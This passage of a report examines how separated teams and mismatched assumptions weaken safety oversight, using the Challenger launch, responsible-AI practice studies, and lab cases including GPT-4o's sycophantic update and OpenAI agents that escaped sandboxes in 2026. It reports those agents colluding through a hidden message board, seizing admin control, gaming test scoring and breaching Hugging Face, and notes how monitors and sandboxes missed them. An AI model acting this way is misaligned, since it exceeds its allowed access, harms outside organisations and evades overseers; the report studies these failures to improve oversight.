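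Allen and colleagues add that even people who sit near each other are unlikely to communicate unless they have some other relation or a reason to talk. A policy researcher who moves to a desk beside the training team but shares no project with it may learn little more than before.

Allen found that people also telephoned each other less the farther apart they worked, so telephones did not make up for distance. He reported this before tools such as Slack became standard in technology companies, and it may not fully apply to them. Unlike a telephone call, a chat channel that anyone can read lets a person in another city follow a conversation without taking part in it.

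Chat tools make it easy to ask questions and search for old answers. They help much less when nobody knows to ask, which is usually the case when assumptions diverge. They also help only people with access to the right channels, and a lab can withhold that access, as OpenAI reportedly did with its embedded assessors.

For example, a safeguards engineer might mention at lunch that the filter for harmful requests skips very long documents because checking them made the product too slow. A colleague at the table who was drafting the lab's public commitments would correct the draft. If that colleague worked in another office and relied on a launch document that describes a filter on every request, they could easily message the engineer but would have no reason to ask.

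### Structural secrecy and the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, and NASA had kept flying the shuttle.

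The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that led to the Challenger launch and attributed part of what went wrong to "structural secrecy". *System Effects* defines this as the way an organisation's structure, and people's dependence on others for information, obscured how serious a problem was from those responsible for oversight. Vaughan rejects the usual explanation, that individuals kept bad news from their superiors, because everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage and its history. The overseers lacked an independent view of how dangerous it was.

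Before each flight, NASA held a four-tiered review that was formal, adversarial and open to all. But the reviewers relied on the project's own engineers and managers for data and analysis. Once the project had judged the damage acceptable, the next tier started its assessment from that judgement. According to Vaughan, the reviews therefore ratified the decision to keep flying, though they could have reversed it.

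Qualifications could also disappear as information moved between documents and meetings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes a clear case. In November 1980 NASA classified the booster joint as "1R". The "R" stood for redundant, and meant that the second O-ring would seal the joint if the first one failed. But according to the same entry, nobody could verify this once pressure in the motor passed about 40% of its expected maximum. A reader who saw only the label would not have known that the backup was in doubt. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center changed the classification to "1" in December 1982. When the commission later asked a senior shuttle manager about the entry's wording, he said that he would have left out the "R".

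The most serious damage to a primary O-ring in this type of joint occurred on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. The damage did not come up at the headquarters review before the third flight. The Presidential Commission found that booster problems could pass through up to five briefings at Marshall before reaching headquarters review. A chart on Challenger's boosters, given to the commission during its hearings, lists seven levels of review and ends with ["No concerns regarding SRM joint"](#).

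Accounts differ on how far people hid the problem. The commission wrote that NASA "minimized" the joint problems in management briefings and reports, which suggests that somebody chose to play them down. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, argues that the engineers and managers sincerely came to see the damage as normal. When several flights without damage followed one with a damaged ring, they became convinced that they had fixed the fault. When damage later appeared on every flight, they took the regularity as a sign that they understood it. The omission of the 1981 damage from one review fits either account. If Vaughan is right, a lab with entirely honest staff could still have the problem.

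The night before the launch, 34 people at three sites held a two-hour teleconference about the cold weather forecast. Thiokol's engineers in Utah recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), and managers at Marshall challenged their evidence. The Utah group left the call to confer privately, and four Thiokol managers overruled the engineers. They returned to the call to recommend launching, and nobody spoke when Marshall asked whether anyone had anything to add.

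During the teleconference before the Challenger launch, people at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that, during the private discussion, the others expected the launch to be cancelled and Marshall's senior decision-maker was listing the people to call. Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* notes that no safety representative knew about the teleconference.

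### How conditions get lost between hand-offs

A simple calculation shows how quickly a report can lose its qualifications, even when each person who passes it on is fairly careful. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these rates in an AI lab.

Suppose an evaluation finds that a model is safe under four conditions: the lab releases the exact snapshot that evaluators tested, the harmful-request filter is on, the model has no internet access, and sessions last less than an hour. The evaluator reports to a team lead, who summarises the result for a review committee, which advises the chief executive. That makes three hand-offs. If each condition has a 0.9 probability of surviving each hand-off, the probability that all four reach the chief executive is

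0.9^(4 × 3) = 0.9^12 ≈ 0.28, or 28%.

If the probability of survival at each step rises to 0.99, the result is 0.99^12, or about 89%. Having fewer hand-offs also helps:

| Hand-offs | All four conditions survive, at 0.9 each | All four conditions survive, at 0.99 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 96% |
| 2 | 43% | 92% |
| 3 | 28% | 89% |

If each of the four conditions has a 0.9 chance of surviving each hand-off, the most likely outcome after three hand-offs is that exactly three conditions remain, which happens about 42% of the time. The chief executive then reads a report that still has caveats and looks careful, with no sign that one is missing.

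The calculation assumes that losing one condition does not make losing another more likely, and that what happens at one hand-off does not affect the next. Real summaries probably don't work this way. If the four conditions share a paragraph and people either keep or cut the whole paragraph, there is a 73% chance (0.9^3) that all four reach the chief executive after three hand-offs and a 27% chance that none do. Later summaries also tend to be shorter, which would make conditions more likely to be cut at each successive hand-off.

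A written checklist passed along with a result can keep more of its conditions attached, because each person copies them without deciding again whether to include them. It also makes omissions easier to notice, since an empty box is more obvious than a missing sentence. But a checklist includes only the conditions somebody thought to write down, and it doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. The warning about the second O-ring, for example, was written in the same entry as the label that contradicted it.

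### When different assumptions help

There is a good case for leaving some differences alone. If evaluators believed everything that engineers believed, they would miss the same faults. Two groups with different assumptions are more likely to catch an error that one of them has made. Lawrence and Lorsch's study of plastics makers also supports this. But the groups benefit only if they compare what they believe. The history of the shuttle's booster joint shows what such a comparison can achieve and what happens without one.

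Thiokol's original analysis predicted that the joint would close tighter under pressure. Engineers at Marshall doubted this. One of them, Leon Ray, told the Presidential Commission that the two sides had "quite a debate" until tests showed the joint opening. The difference in assumptions was useful here because both groups knew about it and had a test that could settle it.

They did much worse on whether the opening mattered. Ray concluded in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and he drafted two memos, in 1978 and 1979, that his branch chief signed and sent to more senior managers at Marshall. The commission found no reply to them, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Thiokol kept questioning the measurements. Marshall's management did not accept until 1982 that the second O-ring could stop working as a backup.

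People reviewing the same shuttle booster joint for NASA held opposite beliefs about the purpose of its second O-ring. A committee that studied the shuttle's readiness in 1980 understood from a telephone call that the second O-ring was mainly there to test the first, and that the joint did not need a backup. George Hardy, who had managed the booster project at Marshall, later testified that this was "totally foreign to me" because a backup was a design requirement. The committee had written its understanding in a report, but the contradiction seems to have had no effect until investigators asked about it after the Challenger accident. The committee had also asked NASA to pressure-test a booster case with one O-ring removed, and NASA replied that its existing and planned tests were sufficient.

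Bringing groups together is also not enough if one of them supplies all the evidence. NASA invited challenges at its flight reviews, but its internal safety organisation could not run its own tests, so it had little evidence to contradict the project's engineers. Evaluators at a lab would be in a similar position if they had to rely on the training team's summary of a run.

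## What have studies of technology companies found about separate ethics and safety teams?

Most research on how companies organise ethics and safety work covers technology companies in general, not frontier labs. Since 2019, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who do "responsible AI" work, which aims to make AI systems fair, explainable, private and safe. These people do some of the same work as a lab's safety and policy staff, such as testing products for possible harms, writing guidelines and asking product teams to make changes.

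Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 of these studies. The review covers peer-reviewed papers, published between 2018 and August 2025, that drew on interviews, surveys, workshops or similar work with people in industry. It excludes papers that only proposed a tool or dealt solely with academic or public-sector developers. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for terms such as "fairness", "ethics", "safety" and "red teaming", and then followed citations until they found nothing new. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written papers that met the criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

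Responsible-AI work became more formal over this period. In the earlier studies, people often tested for bias on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist roles, regular testing and internal review committees. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they said people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Complaints in the later studies are more useful for judging how ethics teams work, because more of the companies had such teams.

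### Low priority and short deadlines

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues attribute this to companies' pursuit of profit and fast releases, which leaves the work short of people, time and money.

Many responsible-AI teams are severely understaffed, especially in policy, design and user-facing roles, and their existing posts are often insecure. Companies tend to put their software engineers and data scientists on the main models, so ethics teams are also short of technical skills. Even senior people who work on responsible AI often direct hiring towards products and models.

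Ethics staff also have to work within timetables and budgets set by model developers or product teams. Practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 said this left them time for only superficial tests of bias. Many feared that their reviews were turning into a box-ticking exercise, and some said colleagues avoided responsible-AI work because other jobs came with more resources. Giving an ethics team its own reporting line would not by itself solve this problem, because the team can still depend on a product team for time.

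Startups found it harder to support responsible-AI work than large companies, which more often had dedicated teams. A dedicated team may protect some time for the work, but large companies also have more money, so the comparison does not show that the teams caused the difference.

The figure of 120 is a count of papers, so it is good evidence that the complaint is widespread, but it does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect this work. A paper based on a dozen interviews counts as much as a survey of a thousand executives, and researchers who ask about obstacles will usually hear about some.

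### Policies that engineers cannot use

Policy staff and engineers often have trouble understanding each other. According to Deng and colleagues, people with backgrounds in ethics, law and design struggle to turn policies into guidance a technical team can act on. In interview studies from 2021 to 2024, many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to explain governance goals in a form engineers could build into their work. In workshops, product managers and user-experience researchers, who study how people use a product, often underestimated how much work fairness testing takes and what is technically possible.

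Engineers often lack training in explaining the results of a fairness audit to managers, designers or compliance staff, and they may misread the results themselves. In a 2020 study covered by the review, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by a model.

Measures of fairness show why this is difficult. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A model recommends exactly the qualified people. It passes a test that compares recommendation rates for qualified men and qualified women, but fails one that compares rates for all men and all women, because it recommends 60% of the men and only 30% of the women. If a policy requires only that the model be "fair", the engineer has to choose between these tests. A compliance officer who later reads that the model passed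 may not know that the engineer chose the test.

Generative AI seems to have made this harder. In studies from 2023 and 2024, policy officers and user-experience researchers said generative systems were more opaque than earlier models that sorted inputs into categories, and required more technical knowledge to evaluate and govern.

Research on designers gives more direct evidence about separation. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. In conventional software, a designer can specify how a product should look and behave and hand the specification to engineers, who don't need to know how the designer arrived at it. The interviewees found that this division of work hid information they needed to build AI products.

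If a to-do list creates tasks automatically from a person's emails, its designer has to help decide which emails the model should learn from and which tasks it should leave to the user. The designer also has to know what mistakes the model makes, so that users can correct them. A finished specification handed over at the start cannot cover all this. Successful teams put off settling on a design and showed each other rough, low-level details of their work, which Subramonyam and colleagues call "leaky abstractions".

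The people who write a lab's release rules are in a similar position to these interviewees, though the interviewees were not ethics staff. To write a rule that engineers can apply, the rule writers need to know how the model fails and what the engineers can measure.

### Persuasion without authority

In 2019 many companies had no ethics team. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, seven of them in legal or policy jobs, at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs. One interviewee described running into the question "Whose job is this?" when raising problems such as algorithmic unfairness. Whether anyone listened often depended on the person's seniority and contacts, and companies most often acted because of bad publicity.

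By 2023 more people had official ethics jobs, but they still had to persuade product teams to listen. In a paper that year, Ali and colleagues called them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they promoted changes they had no power to order. The paper found that companies' ethical principles and structures had little connection with what happened to their products.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. All were based in the United States, and 18 worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees. The researchers conducted the interviews between February and July 2023 and did not seek out legal or policy staff.

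The interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. One ethics team added a fairness measure to the system its company used to compare versions of a product, so engineers would see fairness and business results together. A participant said, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Measuring a problem rarely conflicts with a product team's goals, but fixing it may mean delaying a launch or removing a feature.

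At one company, the ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests because people might misuse the answers. The product team saw the ability to answer these requests as an exciting feature to sell. It eventually accepted the ethics team's advice on other parts of the system but kept the disputed feature.

Ethics staff had more power when the law supported them. One participant said that a lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule executives, however strongly they disagreed. This suggests that staff outside a product team can strongly influence it if they have recognised authority and the company fears the consequences of ignoring them. But a lawyer's authority covers only legal questions. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to start work that would badly hurt a product's results if there was no near-term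 legal risk.

A crisis could also give ethics staff more power for a time. During elections or public unrest, product teams at social media companies were more willing to accept restrictions. One engineer built a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content during these periods and later turned it into a broader project.

People in these studies disagreed about how much authority ethics staff should have. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. But the attendees were already interested in responsible AI and had just heard the early findings from the interviews. Nine of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed seemed to think their main job was to supply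 good analysis, and that they lacked the background to make final decisions about products. One was frustrated that product teams gave up ethics for speed but still thought product managers should decide.

### When ethics staff join a project

Ethics teams did not join product development at a set stage. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that the scientist's team joined each project at a different stage, with different resources and a different view of what was going on. On one major launch, the company told the scientist, "You have 3 months before we ship", and said that the findings would not change this, even though it already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

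Joining a project late limits what ethics staff can recommend. One participant said that in the vast majority of cases product teams thought about responsible AI at the very end of development, so this person focused on fixes that were still possible then and spent less time on proposals such as collecting new data. Another company rushed out a list of blocked words before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems at the company. These accounts support the argument Mark Chen made when OpenAI merged safety with research, that safety staff should be involved earlier.

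Ethics staff also had trouble finding out what product teams were doing. Some teams kept release dates secret. One team gave ethics staff no access to the product as customers would use it, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect its outputs. Records were often poor, and sometimes nobody understood a whole model because its original developers had left. Ethics staff spent much of their time building friendly relations with product teams to hear about new work.

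Some ethics teams sat inside product or engineering organisations. Interviewees said this gave them more information about upcoming products, so they could focus on the ones that looked riskiest. This is some of the clearest support in these studies for placing ethics staff close to engineers, although it does not show whether those staff got more problems fixed.

At some companies, ethics staff at first had to chase product teams to take part in ethics reviews. Once senior managers made the reviews a required part of a launch, product teams expected them and had to consider possible harms in advance. The requirement also gave ethics staff more power in negotiations. A 2023 paper by Deng (who later led the review of 161 studies) and other researchers called a similar tactic "piggybacking", which means adding ethics checks to a procedure that product teams already follow, such as a privacy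 review. It also described "bridging", which means using training and documents to explain ideas such as fairness to product teams.

Some companies set up algorithm review boards to examine AI systems. Studies have found that these boards are rare and often lack clear authority, money or a place in the development process, according to Deng and colleagues.

### Disagreements about remedies

In 2020 Schiff and colleagues listed "functional separation" among five reasons why companies fail to put their AI principles into practice. They wanted companies to put people such as policy scholars, philosophers and ethnographers in the same teams as developers, so that both groups could assess a system's effects together while building it. They warned that adding one "ethics engineer" to a team would not be enough if the two kinds of expertise remained separate. They drew on earlier literature and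 a case study of AI in forest restoration, not on interviews or a comparison of companies.

The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed gave this proposal some support. When asked about an ideal future, they said they wanted responsible AI to be part of every process related to product development. However, Bogdana Rakova was an author of both papers, so the papers are not fully independent evidence.

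When Deng and colleagues discuss how organisations hold ethics work back, they write much more about resources than about team structure. They advise companies to build ethics checks into product reviews, model evaluations and launch decisions, because companies easily drop a parallel process when time or money runs short. They also recommend making named people responsible for the results and giving them their own staff, clear authority and a way to escalate concerns. A company could do all this with a separate ethics team or with ethics staff spread among its product teams, and the review does not compare the two.

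The main disagreement the review reports is about how to win executives' support. Many papers recommend stressing the long-term business benefits, such as customer trust, a better reputation and lower legal risk. Zimmer and colleagues argued in 2022 that companies should make these benefits a core part of their strategy. Other researchers warn that companies then adopt ethics tools for public relations, or act ethically only when it suits the business.

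The business argument can leave out work that does not affect a product's main targets. In an example from Ahlawat and colleagues, an engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life on a social media platform, but the product team resisted because this content was too small a part of the platform to move its main targets. Ethics staff who work inside a product team probably feel more pressure to argue in terms of those targets, but the interviews do not test this. Some researchers would instead give practitioners a way to raise concerns outside the company, but they have not settled who would support those who do.

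### What these studies cannot show

Interviews are good for finding problems that company documents leave out, but they rarely show what caused those problems. The 161 papers include 106 interview studies, with an average of 27 participants each, and 28 surveys. Researchers observed and questioned people as they worked in only three of the papers, and used controlled experiments in only two.

To test whether separation does harm, researchers would need to compare similar teams that differ mainly in where their ethics staff sit, and measure, for example, how many serious problems each team found and fixed before release. Without such a comparison, they may blame separation for harm that has another cause. A company that cares little about ethics might put its ethics team far from the engineers and also give it little money, in which case moving the team would change very little.

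Many of the studies also include only one side's account. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people who worked on ethics but not the product managers they argued with, who might have said that the ethics staff misunderstood the product or exaggerated the risks. The researchers found participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts, online groups and recommendations from other interviewees, which may have favoured people with strong views. Rakova and colleagues also relied on recommendations.

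Most participants in the reviewed studies came from Western countries, and only nine papers included people in Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for the share of studies that recruited Americans, about 80% in one place and about 38% in another.

The studies are also old by the industry's standards. Rakova and colleagues finished their interviews about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Ahlawat and colleagues finished theirs in July 2023. Most of the 161 papers are about earlier kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies that develop large generative models.

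Fairness work also differs from work on catastrophic risk. A fairness team can often measure how a product treats different groups of current users, and can correct it after launch. Evaluators at a frontier lab look for rare events that may never have happened, some of which could occur during training or internal use. Many of a lab's safety staff do engineering themselves, so they may need less help understanding technical results than the compliance staff in these studies. But labs also face launch deadlines and competition, so the findings about short deadlines and late involvement are more likely to apply to them.

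Deng and colleagues say researchers should next study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the labs' speed and the high stakes may create different problems. They recommend spending long periods with teams, possibly by joining a company's daily work, but warn that getting access to staff is a significant obstacle.

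## Did mismatched assumptions between teams contribute to recent failures in the labs?

Four recent failures are documented well enough in public to examine this question. Microsoft reportedly tested a GPT-4-based Bing on users in India without clearance from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

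Judging each case requires knowing what each group believed, where that belief came from, who could have corrected it, and whether another structure would have helped. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts. Outside investigators have looked closely only at Hugging Face, and they studied the agents more than the staff.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), they established the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

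Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI released the model publicly in March 2023. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, the Indian news outlet Madhyamam's summary of a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 but confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

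If OpenAI did advise against the test, some people at both companies knew about the disagreement, so this was not a hidden difference in assumptions. Microsoft's product team may still have seen the test differently from the reviewers. In 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*) that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with earlier models. A team that had run such a trial for two years might have thought of GPT-4 as an upgrade to an existing feature, while a safety reviewer would have seen the first public use of a new model. This is a guess, because nobody has published evidence of what the team thought.

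OpenAI's directors are more likely to have held a false belief. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman did not tell them about the test. Madhyamam reports that one director, Tasha McCauley, heard of it informally after a board meeting. Hagey also reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

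The directors therefore depended on the chief executive to tell them what the safety board had decided about his own company's products. These accounts come largely from people involved in the dispute over Altman's dismissal in 2023, and they leave gaps. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it. Zvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16* treats the test as confirmed but attributes it to "someone at Microsoft", so the decision-maker's seniority is unclear.

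Haste is a plausible alternative explanation, since Microsoft was preparing to launch a new Bing. Another is disregard for a board that could not enforce its decisions.

With a direct line to the joint board, OpenAI's directors would probably have learned about the test sooner. To prevent the test, the companies would have needed a stronger measure, such as a technical lock that stopped Microsoft from running a new model until the board had recorded its approval. Moving OpenAI's safety staff closer to its engineers would have made little difference, because Microsoft ran the test.

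### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them even when this could reinforce their doubts, anger or risky impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

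Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and safety, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who talk to each new version before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch based on the automated and A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

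The decision-makers therefore knew that the testers were uneasy, and the two sides disagreed openly about how much weight to give an impression that nobody had measured. Some testers objected to the model's tone and style, but OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem, which was sycophancy.

Confidence in the numbers came partly from a mistaken assumption about what they measured. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also measured how much people liked the model. Flattery could therefore improve a model's results in both training and testing, which made the favourable test result weaker evidence than it seemed.

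The best evidence for a structural problem is that people at OpenAI already knew about the risk. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. Yet its launch process included no test for sycophancy. Distance between the researchers and the launch team could explain the missing test, but so could a lack of time or the work being a low priority. OpenAI did not say where the researchers or the expert testers sat, or whom they reported to.

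OpenAI changed the decision process instead of the reporting lines. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. The testers' unease might have stopped the update under such a rule. But the rule could also block harmless updates, because testers may often feel uneasy about those too. OpenAI has not published how often testers raise such false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether ignoring them was a reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong or a habit.

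### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some protections to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on sandboxes to contain them. The models still reached the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

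OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service for installing software, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

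Staff had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. OpenAI gave the following sequence in a technical report in August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Not stated |
| 27 June | Responders traced unusual network activity to a hacking evaluation that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
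| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed hacking evaluations |
| 19 to 20 July | A security alert led staff to an evaluation, and then to evidence linking it to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluation |

The first of these observations came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the on-call decision came two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepted, in hindsight, that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

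The clearest mismatch concerns the message board. On 27 June, responders had connected it to an evaluation. But according to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered. They therefore treated the incident as a compromised software service, while at least some of their colleagues had evidence that agents were cooperating across tests. OpenAI fixed the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed.

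On this account, the best-documented gap was between on-call staff and the leaders responsible for the same incidents, not between safety staff and engineers. OpenAI has not said which team saw the warning signs in May or whom it told. If alignment researchers saw them and security staff never heard about them, the case would be a good example of how separating teams can do harm. If an engineering team saw them and considered them a nuisance, the failure would have more to do with what that team thought was worth reporting.

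### Why the warnings may have looked harmless

The on-call staff's decision in June is easier to understand from a security responder's point of view. Responders who get an alert about unusual network activity usually check whether an intruder has broken in. Tracing the activity to the company's own hacking test seems to rule that out, since models are supposed to hack during the test. An alignment researcher would more likely have asked why agents that OpenAI meant to isolate were sharing what they had learned.

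OpenAI has not published the responders' reasoning, so this explanation is an inference. But the company similarly concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training.

People running the evaluations also had reasons to believe that the environment was isolated. OpenAI had designed it to block direct internet access and to give each run its own container. But many runs shared a login to the same software service, where agents could leave messages for each other. Whoever arranged the login presumably knew that the runs shared a service. It is unclear whether the evaluators knew, or whether anyone in either group had considered that agents could use it to communicate.

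Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI had long used automated systems to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it concentrated them on employees' use of models for coding, not on research runs. An employee who knew that OpenAI monitored its frontier models could have wrongly assumed that it monitored the hacking tests in the same way, though no public evidence shows that anyone did.

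The teams shared some wrong assumptions. Many agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's developers had included these by accident, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a given software flaw allows a successful attack. Somebody would have had to test the tasks to correct the belief that they could be completed. Closer contact between OpenAI's teams would not have corrected it, because they all held it.

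### Other explanations for the attack

Weak security engineering could account for much of the incident. If the virtual machines, network barriers and limits on supporting services that OpenAI added later had already been in place and had held, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever the staff believed. Separation between teams might explain why nobody built these controls earlier, but OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, which is that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

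The models' abilities were also new. The agents used previously unreported software flaws, and OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. This makes the original design of the sandbox easier to excuse than the resumption of the evaluations on 7 July, because staff had by then found an administrator-level takeover of the service the evaluations relied on.

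Such a quick restart also suggests haste. OpenAI has not said who approved it, what evidence that person had, or whether a deadline affected the decision. Without those facts, it is hard to tell whether the decision resulted from haste or ignorance.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better-behaved models would have stopped when they reached the limits of their tasks. This conclusion concerns why the agents misbehaved, so it is compatible with an organisational explanation for why people took so long to stop them.

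A technical change might have sped up the response without any reorganisation. OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor after learning what to look for. An alert also has to reach someone who understands it and can act, and the people who received the 27 June alert let the evaluation continue.

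The structural change most likely to have helped is putting one person in charge of reports of strange model behaviour, with the authority to stop a run. That person could have connected the observations from May and June before July. OpenAI is moving in this direction. It plans to set severity levels that require escalation, name the teams that must take part, and clarify who may pause an activity or approve its return. The July merger of safety and research did not cause the missed warnings, which came earlier, in May and June.

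### How far the investigations can settle it

The independent investigation does not confirm OpenAI's account of who knew what. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the agent records they read date from 7 July or later. Their assignment excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

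They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and saw more than a thousand unredacted records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction judgements, but they stood by their conclusions.

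The evidence about OpenAI's staff comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but the company chose which details to include. The two reports also differ in emphasis about the agents' motives. OpenAI describes agents trying to steal the answers to their tests, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked.

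### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and similar incidents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the testing environment.

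Missing a sign and ignoring it are different failures. If staff noticed a sign and ignored it, that would point to priorities or incentives. If they missed it, the cause might be poor monitoring or information that never reached the right person. The state does not have to choose between these explanations at this stage. It makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", the usual wording for allegations that a plaintiff has not yet proved.

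The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. If the figure is right, it would weaken the argument that the Hugging Face incident was a freak event, but it would not show that divided teams caused the other cases.

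OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

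Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The case could also produce better evidence about the company's structure. If it goes forward, the state can seek the internal messages that would show who received the warnings in May and June and how those people interpreted them. The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

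### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

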